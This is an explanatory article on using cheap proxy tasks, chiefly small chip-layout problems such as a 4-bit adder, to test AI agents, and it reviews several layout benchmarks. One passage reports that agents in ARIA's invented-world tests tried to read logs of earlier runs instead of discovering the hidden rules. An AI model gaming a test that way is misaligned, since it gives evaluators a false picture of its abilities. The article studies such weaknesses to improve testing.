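# Cheap proxy tasks for testing what AI can do in the physical world

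## What a proxy task is and why one is used

A proxy task is a cheap test whose result is evidence about an ability that is expensive to test directly. AI researchers use proxy tasks when they want to know whether an AI system could do work in the physical world, such as designing a computer chip or developing a chemical process, but cannot afford to let it try. Instead of using a factory or laboratory, they give the system a small problem that a computer can both present and grade.

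Testing an AI model on real experiments takes money and time, and the model may damage valuable equipment. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) gives these as reasons to test models beforehand. The potential losses are greater in chip factories than in most laboratories, because contamination or a low yield (the share of chips that work) can go unnoticed through several further processing steps. Real results are also noisy, so a single success or failure reveals little. *ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that a physical experiment is also hard to restart from exactly the same state, which makes it difficult to compare two AI systems. The first system uses up the sample and leaves residue in the vessel, so the second starts from a different state, whereas software can be reset exactly.

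The target ability is the ability of interest, which is expensive to test directly, and the proxy task stands in for it. The test is taken by an agent, which is an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chatbots, that acts in steps, calling tools and using their results to choose the next step. If the task involves experiments, a program called the oracle returns their results, following rules the agent cannot see. Another program, the verifier, checks whether the agent's final answer is correct.

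When examiners judge a pilot in a flight simulator, flying a jet safely is the target ability, and a session of simulated take-offs and landings is the proxy task. American regulators accept a simulator score as evidence about a pilot, but not as the only evidence. eCFR's *§ 61.64 Use of a flight simulator and flight training device* (eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations) lets a pilot take the whole practical test for a new type of jet in a high-grade simulator if they already have enough experience in real aircraft, such as 500 hours in the type itself or 1,000 hours in two other jets of the same class. A pilot without that experience must either fly a take-off, two kinds of approach and a landing in a real aircraft, or accept a certificate that bars them from commanding that type until they have flown 25 hours under observation. Any simulator score should be treated with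 care because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens in the physical world.

### Designing and making a chip

A chip is a piece of silicon, often no bigger than a fingernail, that carries millions or billions of transistors, tiny switches that turn a current on or off in response to an electrical signal. Because there are too many to draw by hand, engineers use something like a programming language to describe what the circuit should do, such as add two numbers. Software translates the description into logic gates, small groups of transistors that each compute something simple, such as whether two inputs are both on. This produces a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them but not their positions. The next step is layout, in which software chooses where each component sits on the chip and draws the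 wires between them, a process called place-and-route. Position matters because long wires slow signals down and waste power, and wires that touch by mistake ruin the circuit. After checking timing and spacing, the engineers send the factory a set of drawings, one for each layer of the chip.

The factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon commonly 30 centimetres across that holds hundreds of copies of the chip. Machines build all the copies together, layer by layer. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the drawing for one layer onto it, and then remove, add or alter material only where the pattern leaves the surface open. Pure silicon conducts poorly, so an early step, called doping, adds small amounts of an impurity. A phosphorus atom contributes a loose electron, while a boron atom leaves a gap that electrons can move into. A transistor consists of neighbouring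 regions doped in these different ways. Later steps add insulation and the metal wires. A full run takes hundreds of steps and commonly two or three months. Developing a process means finding the temperatures, gas doses and times at which every step works.

Layout is the last large stage of design, and doping is among the first stages of manufacture. Both have toy versions. For layout, the agent is given the netlist of a small adder, a circuit of perhaps a few dozen gates that adds two binary numbers, and must place the gates on a grid and connect them with as little wire as it can. For doping, the agent is given a material that barely conducts and a list of candidate impurities. It asks an oracle what happens when it adds a given amount of an impurity, and must work out from the answers which impurities make the material conduct. Many variants of these tasks would serve as well. Yanguas-Gil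 arranges tests for materials work in levels, from written questions, through single machine commands, to a closed loop in which the agent keeps experimenting on a simulated machine until it meets some requirement. The doping task belongs near the top level, and so does the adder task if the agent can revise its layout after seeing how much wire it used.

### The five parts of a test

Any test of this sort specifies what the designers hide, what the agent may do, what it observes, what resources each action uses, and how the verifier scores the answer. Qiu and colleagues divide ChemWorld, a program that builds simulated chemical worlds, in much the same way. Each world is a pair (W, θ), where W is the public description and θ holds the laws and material properties that only the evaluator knows. The agent gets a contract listing its actions, instruments, observations, resources, stopping rule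 and scoring rule, and it can learn about θ only through these.

In the doping problem, the designers hide the rule that links impurities to conductivity, and the agent has to find it by experiment, as it would in a laboratory. Software also lets researchers change one law and nothing else, which a laboratory does not. Qiu and colleagues raised the exponent in a law that governs how a product divides between two liquids from 1.00 to 1.75, then ran the same actions with the same random noise. More of the product ended up in the organic liquid, and only the changed law could have caused it. However, a simulation leaves out anything that nobody wrote into the program. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists wear, temperature effects and turbulence among the things that robot simulators omit or simplify. In a real semiconductor, a stray contaminant can affect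 the results, and suspecting that such a cause exists may be the hardest part of the research. The adder problem is difficult because of the number of possible arrangements, so it need not hide anything.

In a proxy task, the agent picks its actions from a menu. It still has to put them in a workable order, and it can choose wrongly. In one failure that Qiu and colleagues planned in advance, the first command called for a separation when there was nothing yet to separate. The program rejected the command, recorded the cost of the attempt and left the simulated materials unchanged. Mistakes with real equipment are seldom so harmless. A wrong command can spoil the sample or damage the machine, and that risk is one reason people use proxies. Proxy tasks also usually leave out manual skills, such as weighing, cleaning and noticing a leak, unless they are specifically about robots.

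The AI mostly receives observations as numbers. Yanguas-Gil describes virtual process tools, simulators of a manufacturing machine that turn settings into measured results, add noise to those results and limit them to a realistic number of digits. Random noise is easier to simulate than other instrument errors, such as drift and responses to things the instrument is not supposed to measure. Qiu and colleagues say they have not calibrated ChemWorld's instruments to any particular device, and *Physical AI* (2026) names robot touch as a weak point, since many touch sensors work by deforming a soft material that simulators capture only roughly. Software can also give agents access to information they should not have. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), a British research-funding agency's account of its tests in invented worlds, reports that agents sometimes tried to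 read the logs of earlier attempts instead of rediscovering the rules, until the team isolated the runs from one another.

A proxy task can use a budget to represent the time, materials and money that real experiments consume. In a demonstration run in ChemWorld, an agent took 15 actions and used all four of its permitted measurements, 0.85 of its 1 millilitre of sample, and 8,158 of its 10,440 simulated seconds. A budget like this forces the agent to decide which experiments are worth running. Some tests also put a price on every simulated wafer. But a simulated second need not take a real second, and the prices are only as realistic as the designers make them. In a problem about mixing materials, ARIA charged the same for every experiment, whatever it involved. Budgets also usually leave out delayed consequences, such as contamination that surfaces several steps later.

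Scoring is where simulation seems to improve most on reality, because a fixed program can apply the same rule to every answer quickly and repeatedly. But the program needs a written definition of success, and that definition can be wrong. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that counts a robot's insertion of a part as successful because the part reached the right depth, although it would not have held in a real fixture. Similarly, a verifier for an adder layout can confirm that every connection exists and that no wires touch, and it can total the wire length. A production layout must also meet its timing requirements, shed heat and tolerate small manufacturing errors, so a verifier that ignores these requirements will pass layouts that no chip company could sell.

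Even so, a simplified test need not mislead. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the mismatch between the simulated world and the real one, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a given robot controller does in each. If J_sim is the controller's expected score in simulation and J_real its expected score in reality, the performance gap is |J_sim − J_real|. Nobody can close the reality gap completely, but a controller that tolerates the differences will do about as well in reality as in simulation. Another controller may score highly by exploiting the simulator's errors, in which case even a modest mismatch in the physics can produce a large drop in performance. The performance gap therefore depends on the method under test as well as on the simulator, so checking a simulator with one agent doesn't guarantee that its results will hold for another.

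### Three claims a good score might support

People cite a good score as evidence that the agent can do this task, that it can do the real job, or that it can handle unfamiliar problems in general. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and test designers have often supplied little. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from papers published between 2018 and 2024. It examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing the test is supposed to measure. Fewer than one test in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of validity.

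The score nearly settles whether the agent can do this task if the agent succeeds repeatedly, on fresh versions of the problem, and without a shortcut, meaning a way to score well without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Repetition matters because language models give different answers to the same request. Yanguas-Gil describes an agent that tuned the same simulated process in ten separate runs and returned clearly different settings, even from the same starting point. Yet only 16% of the tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fresh versions matter because an agent may remember a good layout for a small adder, which is a textbook circuit, instead of finding one.

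Even a small step from a proxy task towards the real job can change the result. Yanguas-Gil reports scores for agents that had to write commands for a machine that grows thin films. When the request named the chemicals, an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored a perfect 1.0. When the request named only the film, so that the agent had to work out the chemicals, it scored 0.72. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 1.0 and 0.96, so this weakness had mostly gone, but nobody could have predicted its size from the easier test. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a similar problem with legal research tools. Vendors advertised the tools as free of invented content because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found such content in more than 17% of queries. Reynolds argues that two well-supported steps do not automatically make a supported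 chain. One study may show that an agent lays out small adders well, and another that engineers with AI help produce good chips, without either showing that the adder score predicts the quality of the chips. To support a claim about the real job, researchers have to compare proxy scores with real outcomes.

Adding tests in more fields is a natural way to support the claim about unfamiliar problems in general. Reynolds objects that this widens coverage without showing how the result extends past the fields covered, since an agent could pass every test in a collection through a general ability or through a set of narrower ones that happen to suffice for that collection. Agreement between tests doesn't resolve this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 tests, found that rankings of models agree as strongly between tests of supposedly different abilities as between tests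 of the same one. That could reflect a general ability or, as the study suggests, the tests may fail to tell the abilities apart, and the correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right. Problems that differ in ways likely to make the agent fail provide better evidence, and results on these are uneven. In ARIA's invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 discovered all five in chemistry but no more than three in ecology, physics or genetics, even though ARIA counted only the best of three attempts in each.

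## Placing and routing a small adder, step by step

A small adder is a convenient proxy task for chip layout because a person can work through the whole problem by hand. A 4-bit adder takes two numbers between 0 and 15, each written as four binary digits (bits), and a carry-in bit, which lets engineers chain adders together. It returns a 4-bit sum and a carry-out bit.

The simplest design, the ripple-carry adder, adds the way children learn to on paper. It has one full adder for each position, and each passes its carry to the next. To add 7 and 1, it adds 0111 and 0001. The rightmost position produces a 0 and a carry, and so do the next two. The last position adds the carry to two 0s and produces a 1, so the result is 1000, which is 8.

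A full adder contains five gates of three kinds. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, an AND gate if both are, and an OR gate if at least one is. XOR1 and AND1 each take the two bits to be added, a and b. XOR2 and AND2 each take the output of XOR1 and the incoming carry. XOR2 outputs the sum bit. The OR gate combines the outputs of the two AND gates into the outgoing carry.

Four full adders make 20 gates. With nine input bits there are 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs, and a program can try them all in a fraction of a second. A 32-bit adder of the same design has 2⁶⁵ possible inputs, about 3.7 × 10¹⁹. That is too many to try, so engineers have to test a sample or prove mathematically that the circuit is right.

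### From netlist to placement

The netlist for the 4-bit adder has 20 gates and 29 connections. Twenty-four of the connections join two or more gates, and the other five only carry results out. Testing the netlist on all 512 input combinations reveals any mistake in the logic before layout begins.

Engineers usually build circuits from standard cells, which are ready-drawn gates of equal height that fit together in rows and share power lines. The software that translates a design into cells also simplifies it, which can reveal mistakes. The *FAQ* of Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures many small designs together on one chip, warns that a design reduced to only eight cells has probably lost nearly everything, perhaps because its author left the inputs or outputs unconnected. Simplification can also make a test too easy. Many cell libraries include a full adder as a single cell, and an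 agent that uses it has four cells to place instead of 20. A test designer who wants a 20-gate problem has to forbid that cell.

Placement gives every gate a position. The usual measure of a placement is its wirelength, an estimate of the total wire it needs. For each connection, the estimate takes the smallest box that encloses all the gates on it and adds the box's width to its height:

wirelength = Σ over connections of [(max x − min x) + (max y − min y)]

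Suppose the five gates of one full adder sit in a single row, one unit apart, and we ignore the pins that lead outside. Order A is XOR1, AND1, OR, AND2, XOR2. Order B is XOR1, OR, XOR2, AND1, AND2.

| Connection | Gates it joins | Length in order A | Length in order B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input a | XOR1, AND1 | 1 | 3 |
| Input b | XOR1, AND1 | 1 | 3 |
| Output of XOR1 | XOR1, XOR2, AND2 | 4 | 4 |
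| Incoming carry | XOR2, AND2 | 1 | 2 |
| Output of AND1 | AND1, OR | 1 | 2 |
| Output of AND2 | AND2, OR | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 9 | 17 |

Five gates can be placed in only 120 orders. These two are the extremes, and all the others need between 9 and 17 units. The whole adder has 20 gates in 20 slots, which allows 20! placements, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer checking a billion placements per second would need 77 years to check them all.

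The problem is easier than that number suggests. One natural placement uses a grid of four rows and five columns, with each full adder's gates in a separate row in order A, and has a wirelength of 42. Folding each full adder into a compact block two rows high gives a much shorter wirelength. In the placement below, the number in brackets is the position of the gate's full adder, counting from 0 on the right of the sum.

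| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | AND1 (0) | OR (0) | XOR2 (1) | AND2 (1) | XOR1 (1) |
| Row 2 | XOR1 (0) | AND2 (0) | XOR2 (0) | OR (1) | AND1 (1) |
| Row 3 | AND1 (3) | OR (3) | XOR2 (2) | AND2 (2) | XOR1 (2) |
| Row 4 | XOR1 (3) | AND2 (3) | XOR2 (3) | OR (2) | AND1 (2) |

This placement has a wirelength of 31, which is the minimum possible. Seventeen of the connections join two gates and need at least 1 unit of wire each. The other seven join three gates and need at least 2 units each, so the total can't be less than 17 + 14 = 31.

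A short program can get to 31, or close to it, without any such reasoning. It starts from a random placement and swaps two gates at a time, keeping every swap that shortens the wires and, early on, some that lengthen them, so that it doesn't get stuck. This method, simulated annealing, is decades old. For a test designer the result is awkward. If wirelength is the only score, good agents will all reach the same ceiling, and the test can't tell them apart. Adding fixed positions for the outside pins, or cells of different widths, would make the best answer less obvious. (In real libraries an XOR cell is usually wider than an AND cell.)

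### Routing and the checks

Routing draws the wires in layers of metal above the gates. A common arrangement uses one layer for horizontal wires and another for vertical ones, with small links between the layers, called vias, where a wire changes layer. Two wires can then cross without touching. Each of the adder's connections joins two or three gates, and for connections that small, the wirelength formula gives exactly the length of the shortest possible wire if nothing is in the way. But wires often need the same tracks, and some have to take detours that the formula ignores, so a placement with a low wirelength can still be hard to route.

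Real layouts also need room for things that a toy grid leaves out. According to Tiny Tapeout, the standard settings fill only about 60% of the area with logic, because wiring tends to take more space than the gates. The software also adds cells that compute nothing. Some hold the silicon under the transistors at the right voltage, and others protect the transistors from electric charge that builds up during manufacture.

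After routing, engineers run several checks, each of which can miss errors that another detects. The design-rule check compares the drawn shapes with the factory's rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires. It detects wires so close together that the factory might print them as one, but it misses a wire that goes to the wrong gate if the wire's shapes follow the rules.

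The layout-versus-schematic check detects the misdirected wire. It identifies the transistors and their connections from the shapes in the layout, then compares the resulting circuit with the netlist. A layout that matches a faulty netlist still passes, so the adder also needs the 512 trial inputs to show that the netlist adds correctly.

The two checks can give different results for a harmless change. In a full adder, AND1 and AND2 never output 1 together, because AND1 outputs 1 only when a and b are both 1, and then XOR1 outputs 0, which makes AND2 output 0. An XOR gate could therefore replace the OR gate without changing any sum. An adder with this replacement would pass the test on trial inputs but fail the layout-versus-schematic check unless the agent also changed the netlist. A test designer has to decide whether the task is to build this particular circuit or any circuit that adds.

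Timing analysis adds up the delays along every path through the circuit. In the 4-bit adder, the longest path runs through nine gates: XOR1, AND2 and OR in the first position, then AND2 and OR in each of the other three. A slow adder passes all the other checks but still gives wrong answers on a fast chip, because the next circuit reads the output before the carry has arrived. The risk is small for an adder this size. Tiny Tapeout gives a clock speed of at least 50 MHz for its chips. At 50 MHz, the clock ticks every 20 nanoseconds, which leaves more than 2 nanoseconds for each of the nine gates. A gate typically needs a small fraction of a nanosecond.

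### The objection from free software

The main objection to the adder task is that free software already does it, so an agent that uses this software shows little beyond the ability to run a program. *Large Language Models in Physical Design* (Wu, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenROAD, a free layout program, as a "push-button" flow whose default settings let people without expertise get reasonable results. The starter template in *GF180MCU Run 3*, wafer.space's announcement of a shared manufacturing run, uses one command to turn a circuit written in Verilog, a standard language for describing hardware, into a finished layout. One Tiny Tapeout user reported getting the layout for a 4-bit circuit that shifts binary digits sideways "within minutes".

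Running the program is still some evidence of skill. Chip engineers also use software to place gates, and their tools are hard to master, with hundreds of commands and options. Some general-purpose models have failed even at this. In a comparison that Wu and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's small 2024 model GPT-4o-mini completed only 1% of a set of OpenROAD scripting tasks. But engineers are needed most when the default settings fail. They read reports of broken rules or late signals, guess at the cause, change something and run the tools again. An agent almost never has to do this for an adder, so the objection seems right for this circuit.

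One answer is to remove the layout tool. If the agent can still write and run code, it will probably write the annealing program described above, which it will have seen many times in training. Wu and colleagues call agents that write the source code of design tools "code-level" and agents that operate existing tools "flow-level". Without a layout tool, the adder becomes a small, easy code-level task. If the agent can't run code either, it has to keep track of 20 positions and 24 connections in text, which is difficult for a different reason and is not how any engineer works.

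Invented design rules are more useful, because a remembered layout doesn't help the agent satisfy them. Suppose no two XOR gates may be neighbours. The 31-unit placement above is then illegal, because its middle column consists of four XOR gates, and the agent has to find out whether another placement reaches 31 or whether the rule requires extra wire. A designer can write new rules for every attempt, which supplies the fresh versions needed for a trustworthy score. The weakness is that many rules take only a line or two to add to an annealing program. The best rules probably interact, so that obeying one makes another harder to satisfy, or apply to the wires as well as the gates.

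An unfamiliar cell library changes the netlist too. If the library contains only NAND gates, which output 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise output 1, a full adder takes nine of them and the whole circuit takes 36. The agent must redesign the logic, and the 512 trial inputs test whether the new design works. Free software can also do this conversion once somebody has described the new cells in the required format. If the agent has that software, the variant mostly tests the real but narrow skill of writing that description correctly.

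A third wiring layer gives wires more room to cross, so a legal layout becomes easier to find. Finding the best layout becomes harder, though, because the agent has more routes to compare and must decide when changing layers is worth an extra via. The 180-nanometre process that wafer.space uses has five metal layers ("180-nanometre" names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer). For a circuit as small as the adder, a strict limit of two layers, or even one with a few permitted crossings, probably makes a better puzzle.

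In the most demanding variant, the agent draws the shapes for every transistor, roughly 150 of them across the 20 gates. The inside of a standard cell has already been checked, but here all of it is new, so there is far more for the design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks to catch. Push-button software for standard cells is of no direct use. Recalling a textbook circuit may help, such as the compact full adder with 28 transistors, but the agent would still have to turn the circuit diagram into a legal drawing. Engineers do this kind of work when they create cell libraries, memories and analog circuits, but seldom when they lay out ordinary digital logic. A good score would therefore be better evidence about a smaller part of the profession. Transistor-level drawing under invented rules seems the best of these options for testing whether an agent can cope with a layout problem that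 no program solves for it.

### Letting the agent redesign the adder

In most of these variants, the agent lays out a circuit that someone else chose. It could instead choose the adder's structure, where improvements are still possible. A ripple-carry adder is small but slow, because each position waits for the carry from the one before.

Prefix adders shorten the wait by working on blocks of positions at the same time. For each block, the circuit computes whether the block produces a carry by itself and whether it would pass on a carry that came in. A merge combines these facts for two neighbouring blocks. Ignoring the carry-in, a 4-bit ripple design uses three merges, one after another. A faster design merges position 1 with position 0 and, at the same time, position 3 with position 2. A second round then joins the 1–0 block to position 2 and also to the 3–2 block. This takes four merges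 but only two rounds. For 32 bits, the ripple design needs 31 rounds, while a classic design from 1960 needs five but uses 80 merges instead of 31. An enormous number of possible designs lie between these extremes.

In *PrefixGPT*, Ding, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to search among them. The network has the same type of architecture as a language model, but it outputs adders instead of text. It writes each adder as a list of coordinates, each of which stands for one input or merge. At every step, a filter removes choices that would make the adder invalid. The team first trained the network on a million random valid designs, then rewarded it for lowering the product of area and delay. Its best design improved on earlier methods by 7.7%, and it lowered the average product of the designs it explored by up to 79.1%. The 7.7% figure is a better guide to what a chip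 designer would gain, because a designer builds only the best adder found.

Most earlier AI methods modify an existing adder. Ding and colleagues show that two of these methods give results that depend heavily on the starting design, and that they sometimes find no solution. PrefixLLM, a system from 2024, has a general language model edit a text description of the connections between merges. Such edits often break the rules, and a separate step must then repair the design, which may add hardware. PrefixGPT needs no repairs, but to keep the lists simple, the team fixed one of the two inputs to every merge, which excludes some designs that might be better.

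This variant is appealing as a proxy task because nobody can look up the best answer for a wide adder. But the search itself uses the number of merges as a proxy for area and the number of rounds as a proxy for delay, before anyone has placed a gate. In some of the fastest designs, one merge feeds many others, and the number of rounds doesn't account for the extra time a gate takes to switch when it drives many others. PrefixGPT can also only write adders, so its success is not evidence about general-purpose agents. It does show that the adder can be improved when the structure is open, whereas the fixed 20-gate version can't be improved below 31 units.

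### What each step towards silicon costs

Placing and routing the adder in software costs almost nothing. OpenROAD is free and the job takes minutes on an ordinary computer, so the main expense is the provider's charge for using the AI model.

The cheapest way to get a physical chip is to share one. Tiny Tapeout (2025) charged €50 for a tile, its basic unit of area, on one European run, plus €100 for a circuit board carrying the chip and €25 for shipping. Boards have since become more expensive, and in late November 2026 the Tiny Tapeout shop listed one with a recent chip at €300. JKU Linz, an Austrian university, offers a workshop with a tile and remote testing for €195, and the board for another €300 plus €15 shipping. A tile holds about 1,000 gates, so the adder would fill a fiftieth of it.

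For customers who want a whole chip rather than a tile, wafer.space's *Budget silicon manufacturing* lists 1,000 copies of a design for $3,000 to $8,000, depending on the size of the chip. Orders for the current run close on 9 December 2026, and the parts ship in the second quarter of 2027.

These prices are low because the customers share a set of masks, the stencils through which the factory projects each layer's pattern. A company pays far more for its own set at an advanced node (a recent generation of manufacturing technology). SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, written as the industry was reaching 3 nanometres, puts a mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for the 90 to 45 nanometre generations, over $1 million at 28, over $10 million at 7, and approaching $40 million at 3. For $40 million, a customer could buy 5,000 of wafer.space's largest slots. The wafers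 cost extra, about $30,000 each at 2 nanometres according to TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025).

A company that sells millions of chips can spread the price of the masks over all of them, but for small numbers of chips that price is prohibitive. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, the lithography specialist Harry Levinson gives the example of military electronics. There are only 19 B-2 bombers, so equipping the whole fleet with a new chip would take 19 chips and some spares, and the price of the masks is an issue even there.

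Making the chip also takes months. Chips from the Tiny Tapeout run that closes on 7 December 2026 should ship in June 2027. The *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) from Europractice, a European service that arranges shared runs, allows about four months for a 7-nanometre run, from early April to early August. The wait can be much longer. Tiny Tapeout's eighth run closed in September 2024 but didn't ship until December 2025, because Efabless, the company it used to reach the factory, shut down in between.

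There is little reason to pay to have the adder made, although it would fit on a tile, which has 24 data pins to the adder's 14, and a tester running at 50 MHz could try all 512 inputs in about 10 microseconds. The 130 and 180 nanometre processes are old and well understood, and a 20-gate circuit that passes every check will almost certainly work. If it failed, the factory or the circuit board would be a more likely cause than the agent's layout. The prices matter more for the target ability. An engineer who approves an advanced chip risks tens of millions of dollars and several months on the claim that the checks have missed nothing, and an adder doesn't test an agent under that risk.

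### What twenty gates leave out

The largest omission is scale. The adder has only 24 connections, so an agent can consider each one and even prove that a placement is the best possible. On a chip with millions, the agent must divide the design into blocks, decide where they go before it knows exactly what they will need, and then work within those decisions. Wu and colleagues note that early decisions can strongly affect the final result and that settings that suit one design rarely suit the next. An agent that makes a bad early decision on the adder loses only a few seconds, because it can start again.

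The adder also has no clock. Most digital chips contain registers, small memories that all update on the same tick, and a branching network of wires has to deliver that tick to every register at nearly the same time. A register that receives the tick late may store the wrong value. A test designer could put registers on the adder's nine inputs and five outputs, but delivering a tick to 14 neighbouring registers is easy compared with delivering it to the millions that a large chip may have spread across its width.

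Power delivery problems don't show up at this size for a similar reason. The metal lines that supply current have resistance, so the voltage falls along them. A line with a resistance of 1 ohm carrying 50 milliamps loses 50 millivolts. Gates at the far end then switch more slowly, and their signals may arrive too late. Twenty gates draw too little current for this to matter. They also produce too little heat to affect one another, whereas the busiest circuits on a large chip can create hot spots. The adder's scoring rule may even reward the wrong placement for a large chip, because keeping wires short puts connected circuits close together, and an engineer may need to move them apart if they are all busy.

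Manufacturing yield is also missing. Dust and other random defects ruin some of the chips on every wafer, and a large chip is more likely to have one. In a simple model, the share of working chips is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of chips measuring one square centimetre would work. The adder takes up about 320 square micrometres on a Tiny Tapeout tile, so by the same formula a defect would ruin roughly one copy in three million. Engineers can raise the yield of a large chip by spacing wires more widely or doubling the vias, but the benefit for an adder would be far too small to measure.

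## How AI agents perform on chip and circuit layout tests

In early layout tests, AI models struggled with a much smaller problem than the adder. In *Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications*, Wen and Zhang (2025) gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) a coloured sketch of two vias joined by a strip of metal, with round contact pads on top, and asked for code to draw it. ChatGPT made the metal narrower than the vias. Given clearer instructions, it drew square vias, which are hard to manufacture, and did not cover them with metal. It produced the right layout only after a detailed description and seven rounds of feedback.

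The results got worse when Wen and Zhang removed the measurements from the request and explained what the vias were for. GPT-4o could define a via but didn't infer that the metal should be wider than the via to allow for slight misalignment between layers. The researchers also gave five models 25 small drawing tasks, and many of the errors involved units. Some tasks asked for millimetres, while the drawing software used micrometres. Llama 3 models sometimes drew the shape a thousand times too small and added a comment that the file format uses micrometres.

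### Drawing custom layouts

By late 2026, agents could lay out a working amplifier. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a netlist that fixes the size of every transistor, and the agent must draw all the shapes. This resembles the transistor-level version of the adder task, but uses real design rules. The 165 circuits include amplifiers, voltage regulators, memories and logic. They use 13 process design kits, which are the rule files and device models that describe a manufacturing process. The processes range from 180 nanometres down to 3. The agent has one to 12 hours, depending on the task, and can run layout tools and the full set of checks as it works.

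A separate program then repeats the design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks on the final layout. It also calculates the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the wires, a step called parasitic extraction, and simulates the circuit with those effects included. The score is

S = 100 × G × c₁^w₁ × c₂^w₂ × …

G is 1 if the layout passes every required check and 0 if it fails any. Each c is a credit between 0 and 1 for one goal, such as speed or area, and the weights w add up to 1. For one amplifier, the target area is 240 square micrometres and area has a weight of 0.25. A layout of 306 square micrometres earns an area credit of 240/306, or 0.78, which multiplies the score by 0.78^0.25, or about 0.94. Beating the target earns no extra credit, so an agent can't compensate for a slow amplifier by making it smaller than the target area.

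Li, Ma and colleagues tested seven models on 40 of the circuits, at several levels of reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 4.22 to 80.26 on the 21 public circuits, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, and from 1.43 to 67.01 on the 19 private ones, where GPT-6.1 Sol did best. The public circuits come from published collections, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But the private set also uses commercial software and contains fewer amplifiers, so training exposure may explain only part of the difference in scores, or none of it. There is little evidence about advanced manufacturing, because only one of the 40 circuits uses a 3-nanometre process.

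More reasoning didn't reliably improve scores. GPT-6 Astra's average on the public circuits fell from 80.26 at medium effort to 77.23 at high effort, although with 21 circuits, a single failed layout could explain the drop. Higher-priced models didn't reliably score better either. At high effort, Astra and Sol had almost the same average on the private circuits, but Astra cost $28.19 per task and Sol cost $7.19.

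Given up to one hour to lay out a small amplifier, five of the seven models passed every check at high effort, with scores from 69.94 to 95.54. GLM-5.3 Flash failed both the design-rule check and the comparison with the netlist. GPT-6 Luna passed those two but failed at parasitic extraction. GPT-6.1 Terra made a trade-off typical of layout engineering when it added strips of contacts that hold the silicon at a steady voltage. The strips cut the worst electrical disturbance from 1.31 to 0.037 millivolts but enlarged the layout from 325 to 346 square micrometres. The model then packed the parts more tightly, which reduced the area to 306 square micrometres.

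This is a large advance on two vias, but the comparison somewhat overstates the models' improvement, because in the 2025 test a person had to point out each mistake, whereas these agents had professional checking tools and an hour to use them. It is also hard to say how the best layouts compare with an engineer's, because Li, Ma and colleagues show the layout published with the original amplifier but don't score it.

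### Questions, commands and whole flows

Engineers lay out ordinary digital chips mainly by giving commands to a place-and-route program. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the parts of this job separately. Of its 353 problems, 133 are questions, 210 ask for commands or short scripts, and ten ask for a whole layout. The strongest of the 11 models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both older than the GPT-6 models above. The table gives first-attempt scores on five of the eight types of question and command.

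| Type of problem | Problems | Best model | Median model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 90 | 82.6% | 73.7% |
| Diagnosing the cause of a design problem | 21 | 76.2% | 56.0% |
| Scripts for late repairs | 10 | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Commands for IC Compiler II | 88 | 45.5% | 29.5% |
| Commands for Innovus | 90 | 42.2% | 25.6% |

IC Compiler II and Innovus are the two main commercial place-and-route programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three engineers graded the answers on concepts and diagnosis. Sonnet was also one of the 11 models tested, and it gave its own answers on concepts the highest score, while the engineers put GPT-5.1 slightly ahead.

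Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that models read reports much better than they act on them, but their main results only partly support this. The best score for reading reports was 74.6%, about the same as for diagnosing causes. Scores drop sharply when a model has to write commands, and most of those errors are small. GPT-5.5 got 52 of the 90 Innovus problems wrong, but in 48 of these it chose the right commands and got details wrong, such as writing "-ignore_routing_blockage" for an option that Innovus calls "-no_routing_blkg". An engineer working without the manual might make the same mistakes, so the low scores may reflect poor recall of manuals more than poor knowledge of layout.

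*OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the right reference material helps. Its benchmark, OpenLayout-Bench, includes both single-step tasks and whole layouts. On the single-step tasks for one place-and-route program, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 18.9% without reference material and 60.0% with passages from manuals and guidebooks. It scored 80.0% inside OpenLayout, a system in which separate agents plan, run commands, debug and optimise. The 84.4% in the paper's summary is the success rate within five attempts. The agents use skill packs, which are folders of working scripts and advice from senior engineers. The single-step tasks also come from engineers' working scripts, so some packs may contain something close to the answer. On timing questions, which depend more on calculation, Gemini scored 63.6% with or without the packs.

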